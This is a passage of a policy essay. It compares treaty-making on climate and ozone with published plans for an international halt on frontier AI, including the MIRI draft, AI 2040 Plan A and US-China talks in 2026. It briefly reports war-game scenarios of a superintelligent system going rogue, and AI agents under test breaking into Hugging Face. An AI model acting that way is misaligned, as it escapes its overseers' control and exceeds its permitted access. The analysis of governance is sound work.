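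The list is a poor measure of legitimacy, because some states had a financial reason to join it. Senegal had argued in the plenary that countries rejecting the accord should not get the money it promised. Inside Climate News' *More than a Quarter of World’s Poorest States ‘Associate’ with Copenhagen Accord* reported that fear of losing a share of the $30 billion was one reason 14 of the 49 least developed countries signed up early. Payments had also helped bring more countries into the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

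A year later, a UN conference in Cancún adopted much the same content. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who presided, promised on the first day to work inclusively and transparently, according to IISD's *Daily report for 29 November 2010* (2010). Every country except Bolivia accepted a draft "very similar to the Copenhagen Accord", according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *What happened at Cancun* (2010). Bolivia insisted that its objection meant there was no consensus. Espinosa brought down the gavel to adopt the text anyway and said that consensus did not give one nation a veto (TWN, *Cancún Update No.19*, 2010).

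Five of the six opponents had therefore let through in Cancún much of what they had blocked in Copenhagen. This is the best evidence that procedure mattered to them. But they also had other reasons to give way. A second failure might have ended the UN climate talks, and most countries were already acting on the accord. Bolivia still objected, mainly to the content. It wanted binding emission cuts, and a more open process did not change its mind.

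Adoption came almost a year after the five leaders agreed. A similar delay would be serious for an AI halt, because it is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. It would matter less if the two powers had already started applying the text between themselves, as the accord's supporters did with their pledges.

### The US–China announcement of 2014 and the Paris Agreement

Obama and Xi jointly announced new climate targets in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. Thirteen months later, nearly 200 parties adopted the Paris Agreement by consensus.

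The two powers met much less resistance this time, partly because each said only what it would do itself and did not ask other states to accept a text. This doesn't fully explain the difference, since the Copenhagen Accord had also let countries choose their own targets.

Timing and authority probably mattered more. Other governments had a year to respond to the announcement, compared with an hour in Copenhagen. They had also authorised the process that the announcement fed into. In Durban in 2011 all the parties had decided to negotiate a new agreement by 2015, and in Warsaw in 2013 they had invited every country to prepare its own contribution. The United States and China were early in announcing theirs, and nobody could accuse them of bypassing the UN.

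The two governments did influence the final treaty. They had agreed on a phrase about countries' responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances", which eased an old dispute over how much to ask of poorer countries. Negotiators adopted nearly the same words in Lima a month later, and again in Paris. By then every delegation had had a chance to debate the wording.

The United States and China also helped bring the Paris Agreement into force quickly. It could take effect only after 55 parties that together produced 55% of global emissions had joined. The two countries, which together produced almost 40%, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect that November, less than 11 months after its adoption.

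But states accepted the Paris Agreement partly because it required so little. Each country sets its own target, and the targets have been too weak to meet the common goal. The United States also left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

An AI halt could not rely on voluntary targets of this kind. Every cut in emissions helps a little, even if other countries do less, but a state that stopped only some of its frontier AI development could still build the system that the others feared. The United States and China could instead copy the order of events in the climate talks. They could announce early that they would declare their largest data centres and admit each other's inspectors, while a wider group authorised by all interested states wrote the text of the halt agreement. The drawback is time, because the climate negotiators needed four years to get from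 Durban to Paris.

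## The Montreal Protocol: trade limits and payments that brought in holdouts

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, the day it opened for signature, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*. China and India stayed out until the members agreed to help pay for giving up these chemicals. By 2009 every UN member had joined, and the protocol now has 198 parties.

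The protocol falls somewhere between the small-coalition and multilateral routes. Dugoua (2021) says high-income countries negotiated it, but the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) led the preparatory talks, China sent observers to them in 1986, and eight of the states that signed on the first day were developing countries. The case is useful because the members later changed the text to suit the two largest states outside it.

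### Eleven ratifications and two-thirds of consumption

UNEP's *Article 16* allowed the protocol to enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The earliest possible date was 1 January 1989.

The eleventh ratification arrived on 17 October 1988. West Germany, Italy and Britain ratified on 16 December, and France on 28 December. Because these countries were large consumers, the protocol probably met the second condition only in the last weeks of the year. It still entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after signature, and by then 29 states and the European Community had ratified it.

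A threshold by number of states gives Luxembourg the same weight as the United States. With only the first condition, eleven small countries could have started a CFC treaty that hardly reduced the use of CFCs. The test ban treaty's list of 44 states avoids that problem, but it gives every state on the list a veto. Under a threshold by share, a state can block entry into force by itself only if

$$s > 1 - T$$

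where *s* is its share of the activity and *T* is the threshold. With a threshold of two-thirds, only a state with more than a third of world consumption has a veto, and small consumers cannot delay the treaty at all.

An AI agreement could use shares of computing power in the same way. If the shares matched Epoch AI's figures for computing power added since 2022, the United States would have 72%, China 10% and everyone else 18%.

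| States that ratify | Combined share | Threshold of two-thirds | Threshold above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | Met | Not met |
| United States and China | 82% | Met | Not met |
| Every state except China | 90% | Met | Not met |
| Every state except the United States | 28% | Not met | Not met |

Applied to shares of computing power, the protocol's two-thirds rule would give the United States a veto and let the agreement start without China. To make China's ratification necessary, the threshold would have to be above 90%. The United States and China together would then fall short, and states with almost half of the remaining computing power would also have to join. It would be simpler to require ratification by both countries by name and apply a share threshold to the rest. The agreement could still start without the Netherlands, which matters because of its chipmaking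 machines rather than its data centres.

The protocol also used consumption figures from a year that had already ended, so no government could increase its weight by using more CFCs. An AI agreement could do the same, but computing power is growing so quickly that the figures would soon be out of date.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

Without trade rules, countries could have profited by staying out, because their factories could have expanded to supply members' customers as members cut production. UNEP's *Article 4* was meant to prevent this. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. They then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. They also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and give no new subsidies or credits for equipment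 that would help non-members make the chemicals.

In June 1990 the members met in London and tightened these rules. The 1987 text had barred only developing members from exporting the chemicals to non-members, starting in 1993, and the London amendment extended that ban to all members.

A country outside the protocol could still make CFCs for its own people, but it had fewer and fewer places to sell them. By the London meeting, the protocol's 60 parties accounted for more than 90% of world production and consumption, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The other hundred or so UN members could trade freely only in the remaining market, less than a tenth of the total. Each new member shrank that market, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* points out, so staying out grew more costly. From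 1993, an outsider without CFC factories would also have had almost nobody to buy from.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that the protocol's members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. Threats are less convincing when carrying them out would hurt the country making them, but he argues that outsiders believed this one because the restrictions would also have benefited members by stopping production from moving abroad.

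The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs that did not contain them, but dropped the idea because experts found it impractical. An AI agreement would face the same problem if it tried to ban software that outsiders had written with forbidden models, since customs officers could not tell how it was made.

Article 4 has an exception that an AI agreement could copy. Members may keep importing from a non-member if it has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and they decide that it does. A similar clause could let members go on trading with Taiwan, which might be unable to join.

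### Why China and India stayed out

The 1987 text already let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. It also promised them subsidies and help with technology, but did not specify amounts.

China and India did not think this was enough. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88% of its CFCs, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). The two governments argued that the countries that had caused the damage should pay all the extra costs of repairing it.

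China asked for free substitutes and an international fund financed entirely by industrialised countries. India was more concerned about depending on Western companies, because it would have to buy replacements from them if it gave up chemicals that its own factories could make. Indian critics called this "green imperialism". India therefore wanted the technology itself, but many of the companies were reluctant to hand it over because of their patents.

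China and India had a strong bargaining position because they might later use large amounts of CFCs. Neither used much yet, but by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. At 0.3 kilograms per person, China's 1.1 billion people could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of world production in the early 1970s. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four kept to the protocol's limits. The original members could therefore have made all their cuts and still failed to protect the ozone layer.

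### What the London meeting gave them

China, India and 40 other states that had not joined the protocol attended the London meeting. The members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund that would pay "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs developing countries would face in complying, such as converting factories and buying patents. UNEP's *Decision II/8* started the fund on an interim basis on 1 January 1991, so the fund did not have to wait for states to ratify the London amendment.

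The fund began with $160 million for three years, and members could add up to $80 million as more countries joined. The United States was to pay a quarter of the original sum, about $13 million a year. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. China and India could therefore see that the fund would grow if they joined. It rose to $200 million in June 1991, the month China joined, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. By December 1992, six months after India joined, it stood at $240 million (Hansard, 1992).

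Developing countries also received an equal say in how to spend the money. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. An AI agreement could similarly require majorities among the states that build frontier AI and among those that do not. But if only the United States and China were in the first group, each would have a veto, because a majority would require both.

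The London amendment kept the ten-year delay for developing countries but made the limits much stricter. The 1987 text had aimed to halve CFC use, but now developed countries had to end it by 2000 and developing countries by 2010. In return, the amendment stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. A country that could not meet its limits because this help was inadequate could report the problem, and the other members then had to meet to consider its case before they could begin non-compliance proceedings against it.

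On the last day of the meeting, India's representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese colleague promised to recommend it to their governments. China joined on 14 June 1991, 45 months after the protocol opened for signature, and India joined on 19 June 1992, 57 months after it opened.

Barrett calls the trade restrictions the main incentive for countries in general to join, while Pfluger thinks payments mattered most to China and India. Both could be right. The list of contributions in UNEP's *Annex IV* includes 23 developing countries that had joined before the fund existed. Many states therefore did not need the fund to join, although some probably expected it. China and India had large home markets and their own factories, so the trade ban threatened them less, and they agreed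 to recommend joining only once the members had promised to pay. However, China also wanted to protect its refrigerator exports, and without the trade ban both countries could have held out for more money.

The money was slow to reach India. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) reported that India had received just over $10 million of the roughly $2 billion it expected. By July 2007, total contributions to the fund, which had to cover every developing country, had reached only $2.27 billion. India still stayed in the protocol, and members have continued to pay into the fund. In October 2023 they agreed on a record $1 billion.

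### Changing the limits without a new treaty

The first version of any AI limit would soon become too weak, a problem the protocol also handled well. Members can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratification. Adding chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By Barrett's count, members had adjusted and amended the protocol seven times by 1998.

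An AI agreement could use adjustments to lower its limits on computing power as training methods improve. This would be much faster than the amendment procedure of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States and China might not accept adjustments that other parties could adopt over their objections, but they might accept them if the treaty set a range for the adjustments in advance.

### Which conditions hold for AI chips

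CFCs were unusually easy to give up because manufacturers could replace them. Du Pont and other producers first complained that alternatives would be costly and unrealistic, but then developed them fairly quickly. They were well placed to sell the substitutes, so the protocol gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Consumers hardly noticed which chemicals their refrigerators used. Dugoua reports that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

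Frontier AI has no such substitute. During a halt, companies could keep selling their existing systems, which would soften the loss, but they could not sell anything that did the job of a more capable model. They would therefore have more reason to resist than Du Pont had.

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and production of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated. China and India could build their own CFC factories, but almost no country can make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Some drafts of an AI halt propose refusing to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, which would therefore hurt most of them more than the CFC trade ban did. This would work only if the supplier countries took part, and it would not affect chips that countries outside the agreement already had. As training methods improved, those countries could train more capable models without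 importing more chips.

Staying outside the protocol also brought no military advantage. A country that kept making CFCs gained cheaper refrigerators, but one that kept developing AI during a halt might gain better weapons and cyberattack tools than its rivals. A government that expected such an advantage would want far more than $40 million to stop, and might refuse any payment.

Payments would be hardest to arrange with China. Rich countries paid for the Multilateral Fund partly because they had caused most of the damage and the recipients were much poorer. The United States is unlikely to pay China, its main competitor, to stop, and China is unlikely to pay the United States. A fund would make more sense for countries with little frontier AI of their own. They might join in return for computing power and access to existing models.

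The members could also wait several years for China and India to join, because neither country used much of the chemicals yet. In AI, China is only months behind the United States. If China took 45 months to join an AI halt, as it did with the protocol, it could overtake the participating states long before it signed.

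## Published proposals for an AI halt and who would write the text

Since late 2024, several research and advocacy groups have published plans for stopping or slowing frontier AI by treaty. Most expect the United States and China to write the text. They have detailed how to count chips and check what the chips are doing, but have given much less thought to how a third country would join. One group wants middle powers to go first, and a panel of experts has asked the UN General Assembly to start.

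### The MIRI draft: a council of two

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the fullest text in November 2025, and they expect governments to rewrite much of it. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later.

All parties would belong to a coalition run by an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would set policy and the budget, approve inspections at short notice and appoint the head of a technical body. It would make every new decision by consensus, so each country would have a veto.

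Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both countries, and that both will have an outsized say in practice. They expect that other states with leverage over AI development may get seats on the council later, but leave this to bargaining. The draft has no rule for admitting new members, and MIRI's summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries alone.

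The technical body would track chips, keep a list of permitted training methods and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director-general could change a limit immediately, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. This procedure is a good way to keep the limits current, and it is much faster than anything in the nuclear treaties.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whichever country it is in. A French company would therefore need approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a model far smaller than today's best, while France would have no such power over American or Chinese companies.

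| | United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | Members from the start | May attend sessions if the council invites them |
| Amendments | Take effect for everyone when both agree | May suggest changes, which the council can ignore |
| Training runs in the middle band | Their inspectors approve each one | Must obtain that approval |
| Findings of the technical body | Receive all of them, unfiltered | No equivalent guarantee |
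| Inspections at short notice | Either can block one | May request one |
| Regular budget | Pay all of it | Pay nothing |

MIRI's draft would give other parties less say than the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which lets them vote on amendments and force a conference. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but the conference could not change anything.

The consensus rule would also let the United States block inspections at American sites and China block them at Chinese sites. Each would still monitor the other through its own intelligence services, which the draft explicitly protects. Most other parties could not monitor the two countries nearly as well, so they would have to trust two governments that can exempt themselves from inspections.

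None of the fifteen articles covers accession or entry into force, which is surprising in a draft that aims for worldwide membership. Parties would have 120 days from entry into force to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities, but the draft does not specify which ratifications would start that period. Presumably both powers would have to ratify. It is less clear whether the Netherlands could join by depositing a document or would need the council's consent.

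The draft is an ordinary halt treaty, because its limits would apply once it was in force. An appendix describes a slower path that looks more like a standby agreement. The two powers would first issue a joint declaration and count their own chips. They would then exchange confidential reports and notify each other before large training runs, and other countries could join in using the same reporting forms. The two powers would wait until after these steps to lead negotiations on limits and test the methods for checking them. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, but its advantage over what happened in Copenhagen is that other governments would have used the procedures for some time before anyone asked them to accept a treaty.

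### What members gain and outsiders lose

Under MIRI's draft, only parties may own large numbers of AI chips or the factories that make them. Exporters could normally sell AI chips to parties but not to outsiders. They would also need the technical body's authorisation to sell outsiders ordinary chips made with a 28-nanometre process or better, including phone processors. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, although Scher and colleagues would consider banning that too.

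Chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment than chips. Even a sale between two parties would need the council's consensus, because a country could otherwise join, build up its factories and then leave.

MIRI has also explained how it would persuade reluctant states. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer countries would get technical help. The founding members would pay for monitoring in the early years, when the most non-members would need watching. Countries that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

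In terms of Verdier's model of the NPT, this makes both the reward for joining and the sanction for staying out very large. Most countries cannot make advanced chips, so they would probably join no matter who wrote the text. But the threat is credible only if the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan carry it out. MIRI names the Netherlands and Taiwan as key players, but its draft gives neither a seat on the council. Both would lose sales under rules they could not vote on.

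Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan take the same position it has under the NPT. Taiwan is not a party, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors through an arrangement with the United States. This looks more workable than accession, which China would resist.

A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This would make it harder to copy North Korea's exit from the NPT. A government determined to build dangerous AI might refuse, and the other parties would then have to decide how forcefully to respond.

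If sanctions and other measures failed, the draft would allow a party to sabotage or even bomb facilities that were developing superintelligence, including those of a state that had never joined. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. But a state outside the treaty would not have agreed to any of this, so an attack on it would have to qualify as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many governments would dispute that if the danger was still a forecast, and some might refuse to join a treaty that endorsed such attacks.

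### Is a halt more like an alliance than the NPT?

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a wartime alliance is a better comparison for the institute's plan than non-proliferation. Non-proliferation tries to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, whereas MIRI wants to stop everyone, including the superpowers, from creating superintelligence. The paper cites rivals who joined forces against a greater danger. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it.

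This is a good answer to people who think the United States and China distrust each other too much to cooperate, and it also explains why they might accept heavy costs. MIRI notes that the Second World War, at its peak, cost the United States more than 40% of annual GDP. If governments came to see superintelligence as a threat of that kind, they would care much less about who drafted the agreement.

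But the Soviet Union became Britain's ally only after Germany invaded it, and an equally clear sign of danger from AI might come too late. The Allies also won even though Sweden and Switzerland stayed neutral, whereas a single neutral country with frontier AI could defeat a halt. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is less clear and less external than a hostile army. It also acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and a halt might have to last for decades.

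The alliance comparison therefore helps more to explain why two rivals might start a halt than to design one that 190 states would keep. The NPT's bargains and grievances are still the better guide to designing that broader halt.

### Plan A: a deal between two powers that grows into a consortium

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a year-by-year story of what its authors think governments should do. In the story, an American president persuades China to accept joint controls, which delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors stress that this is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and they give a 5 to 20% chance that something like it will happen.

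Plan A is mostly a slowdown, but it begins with a halt. The unofficial *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the two powers declare their computing power and the whole world stops new training runs. Long negotiations follow, and training resumes under agreed rules. The detailed text is therefore written after the halt, not before it as in a standby agreement. This would save time at the start, but governments would be bargaining while their AI companies stood idle, and either power could walk out.

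In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo described how the deal would spread. It starts with the United States and China but "can't really stay that way", because other states will build AI too and much of the chip supply chain lies outside both countries. The two would consult other governments from the beginning. Within a year or two, most major countries would belong to a Consortium, though not on equal terms. Kokotajlo admits that the authors "handwave" over how much power each member would get.

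In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He doesn't think their membership is strictly necessary, since they can't do much with AI. Alexander was giving only his own opinion, but a treaty based on it would be risky, because China and India were also minor users of CFCs when they held out for better terms.

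Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator above them. Companies would have to publish how they trained their models, so that other governments could see what they were doing and object. The authors are very worried about a few people gaining control of AI, and this arrangement spreads both knowledge and authority. Joining should also be easier, because each government would keep control of its own industry.

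It is much less clear what happens when governments disagree. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees that both countries will ban it. More generally, the world bans whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

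A blogger objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that this is not a decision procedure. The blogger argues that governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute by raw power, and that each would want to know the rules before making itself vulnerable to its main rival. The blogger also doubts that any procedure would suit both powers, since neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement would be a big improvement on the present.

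MIRI avoids this problem by giving both powers a veto. A veto is fairly safe once a halt has begun, because the limits stay in place when the two disagree. Plan A allows development to continue, so a deadlock would favour whoever wanted to press on. The same is true of a standby agreement before activation, when either power could use its veto to prevent the halt from starting.

Plan A barely addresses states that refuse. Kokotajlo expects countries that reach the frontier later to be "roped in too, one way or another", but his plan needs the consent of at least two countries outside the deal. To make the deal reversible, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each power could seize the other's sites, and the owners would probably destroy the chips first. Neither side could therefore use the years of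 the deal to stockpile computing power, and such stockpiling would be a serious weakness in any standby agreement. Canada and Mongolia would get money and jobs, but they would surely want a say in the terms, because they would be hosting sites that a nuclear power planned to seize.

The plan would also have the United States give up its lead in training methods, which companies would publish, in exchange for locking in some of its advantage in computing power. China may not find this trade attractive. The blogger points out that China leads in many other industries and may not believe that a gap of some months in AI threatens it. Kokotajlo accepts that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, though he thinks the United States would be keener on a deal if China were catching up.

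Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. He would now start with domestic regulation in the US, for example by making AI companies spend 80% of their computing power on customers and only 20% on research and training. The US would approach China afterwards if China raced ahead. He argues that the regulation would slow Chinese developers too, because they copy so much from American ones. The first draft of an international halt might then be an American law, which other countries could study and criticise before anyone proposed a treaty.

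### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games with various players. In these games, the United States and China quite often agree to shut down AI development, but usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent system has gone rogue. A treaty with a trigger is meant to secure that agreement earlier.

Otto Barten, director of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time magazine in November 2024. Signatories would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would judge when that point had come. At a minimum, the United States and China would have to sign. Barten expected the most powerful countries would then have their own reasons to check each other and prevent anyone else from building uncontrollable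 AI.

This is the closest of the published proposals to a standby agreement. The 2025 South China Morning Post article put a similar case to Xi and Trump. In a longer 2025 paper, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten added duties that would apply from the start. Developers would need close oversight for any model above a set amount of computing power, and an international network of safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

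Much depends on how that network would decide. Safety institutes belong to governments, so an American institute might hesitate to declare a leading American model too dangerous. If every institute had to agree, either power could block a halt. If one institute could trigger a halt, a government that was falling behind could use its own to stop its rivals. Requiring a large majority would be fairer and give other countries a reason to join, but both powers would have to accept that outsiders could stop their companies.

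Scher and colleagues object to waiting for a trigger. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that a halt has to begin before anyone trains such a model. Delay also lets chips spread, which makes a later halt harder to verify. These objections are strong against a treaty that does nothing until the trigger is met, but weaker against one that requires members to register chips and admit inspectors as soon as it enters into force. The trigger could also be set cautiously.

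### Starting without the United States and China

Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti and colleagues assume that neither superpower will cooperate at first. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that middle powers lose whether AI escapes human control or one superpower uses it to dominate the rest. In related work they use the term "vassal's wager" for the usual alternative, in which a country sides with a superpower and hopes to keep its sovereignty.

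Their coalition would begin by banning work on superintelligence among its members and verifying the ban. It would pressure outsiders through trade restrictions, and increase the pressure as more countries joined. Eventually it would be strong enough to influence the superpowers.

Such a coalition could not legally bind Washington or Beijing, but it could put economic pressure on them by withholding chips and chipmaking machines. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others have considerable capital, technology and market size when they act together, but can't match either superpower in all of AI.

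An embargo would stop the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running, and most of those are in the United States. According to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" and France's more ambitious projects might together reach 2% of global computing power when they open in 2027. American companies could therefore go on training frontier models for some time after deliveries stopped.

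The United States relies heavily on Taiwanese chips, whereas China has had to build its own industry because export controls already deny it the best foreign equipment. Cutting off both countries would therefore probably hurt American developers more. Washington would see this as helping China and could pressure allies that depend on it for defence, as it did South Korea in the 1970s.

In 2026 the chip suppliers are moving closer to the United States. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as members of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said that governments should not view AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Some countries have not committed to one side. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to both Pax Silica and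 a rival Chinese coalition (Taipei Times, 2026), which is still far from joining an embargo against both powers.

Middle powers are therefore unlikely to force a halt, at least until their governments are much more frightened of AI. They could still write a good text. A draft from Seoul, The Hague and Ottawa could be ready when a reluctant power changed its mind, as the American and British test-ban draft of 1962 was, and it would contain terms that the chip suppliers could accept. The drafters would have to leave room for what Washington and Beijing are likely to demand, or the text could end up like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

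### Starting at the UN

The 2025 report *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* proposed starting with all states, through a special session of the UN General Assembly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The expert panel behind it reported to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents. Jerome Glenn, a futures researcher, chaired the panel, and its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

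The panel recommended a global observatory to watch progress towards AGI, a system for certifying that AI is secure, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. It also proposed a UN framework convention that would sort AI into levels of risk and set an international response to each, including "red lines or tripwires" on development. Such a tripwire could trigger a halt, though the panel did not draft one.

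The main reason for starting at the UN is that uncontrolled AI would endanger every country, including those that don't help build it. The panel argued that competition between nations and companies would otherwise speed up risky development and weaken security. It thought a convention could provide a legitimate basis for governing AGI that was open to all. It also wanted the benefits of AGI shared fairly, which matters to countries that would give up the chance of better medicine or faster growth.

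Including more governments in the drafting also has practical advantages. A government that has helped write the rules can defend them at home more easily than one that receives them from Washington and Beijing. Chip suppliers other than Taiwan could make their demands before the text was final, while Taiwan would need a separate arrangement. The United States and China might find it easier to accept a request from the whole Assembly than a proposal from each other.

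A framework convention can be negotiated quickly because it can leave the hardest commitments to later protocols. Governments negotiated the UN climate convention in about 15 months, from February 1991 to May 1992. They took until 1997 to adopt binding emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, which entered into force only in 2005. The Montreal Protocol on ozone came much sooner, two and a half years after its framework convention. But both frameworks required little, so the speed of the first negotiation is weak evidence of how long a halt text would take.

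The framework could still do much of the preparation for a standby agreement. Its members could agree on how to measure computing power, train inspectors and decide what evidence should count towards a tripwire. The United States and China could work on a halt protocol in parallel, as the two superpowers did on chemical weapons. If either power stayed out of the framework, the other members could continue with the standards and training but would have no frontier data centres to inspect.

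## The US–China and United Nations talks on AI in 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the United States and China nor the United Nations has started drafting an agreement on halting AI development. The two countries have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. The UN has held one conference on AI governance, open to every state, and has a scientific panel that reports on the evidence. The United States and China could make a halt work, but Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls to slow AI development, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

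### The Beijing summit in May

The US and Chinese governments had held one official meeting on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that it produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American limits on chip exports. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

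The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails" and had "talked about possibly working together" on them. The two leaders signed nothing on AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement of 19 May, reproduced in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentions only "constructive exchanges" and an agreement to "hold dialogue between the two governments".

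The White House was slower to confirm even that. Its fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), begins by promising to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, Geopolitechs noted that Washington had still not formally announced an AI dialogue, though Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

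Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors, but Trump told Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Bessent's aim was much narrower than a halt, because both governments could keep AI away from criminals and terrorists without limiting their own companies.

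Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the American and Chinese accounts of the whole summit and concluded that the two sides meant different things by "stability". She called this a "mutually useful ambiguity", since each could present the result at home as it liked. A halt agreement would have to be more precise, because inspectors would need to know exactly what to check.

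### The dialogue and incident channel agreed in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last night, the White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes its announcement of a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for incidents.

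Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody outside the talks knows which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert, or what each side would have to tell the other. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The published terms don't make clear whether Washington would have to report a similar breach to Beijing.

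The gap matters for a standby agreement because the drafters would have to settle a very similar question. If the two powers could agree on which incidents to report, they would have a starting point for listing the events that should trigger a halt. An alert is far easier to accept, though, because the government that sends it does not have to stop anything.

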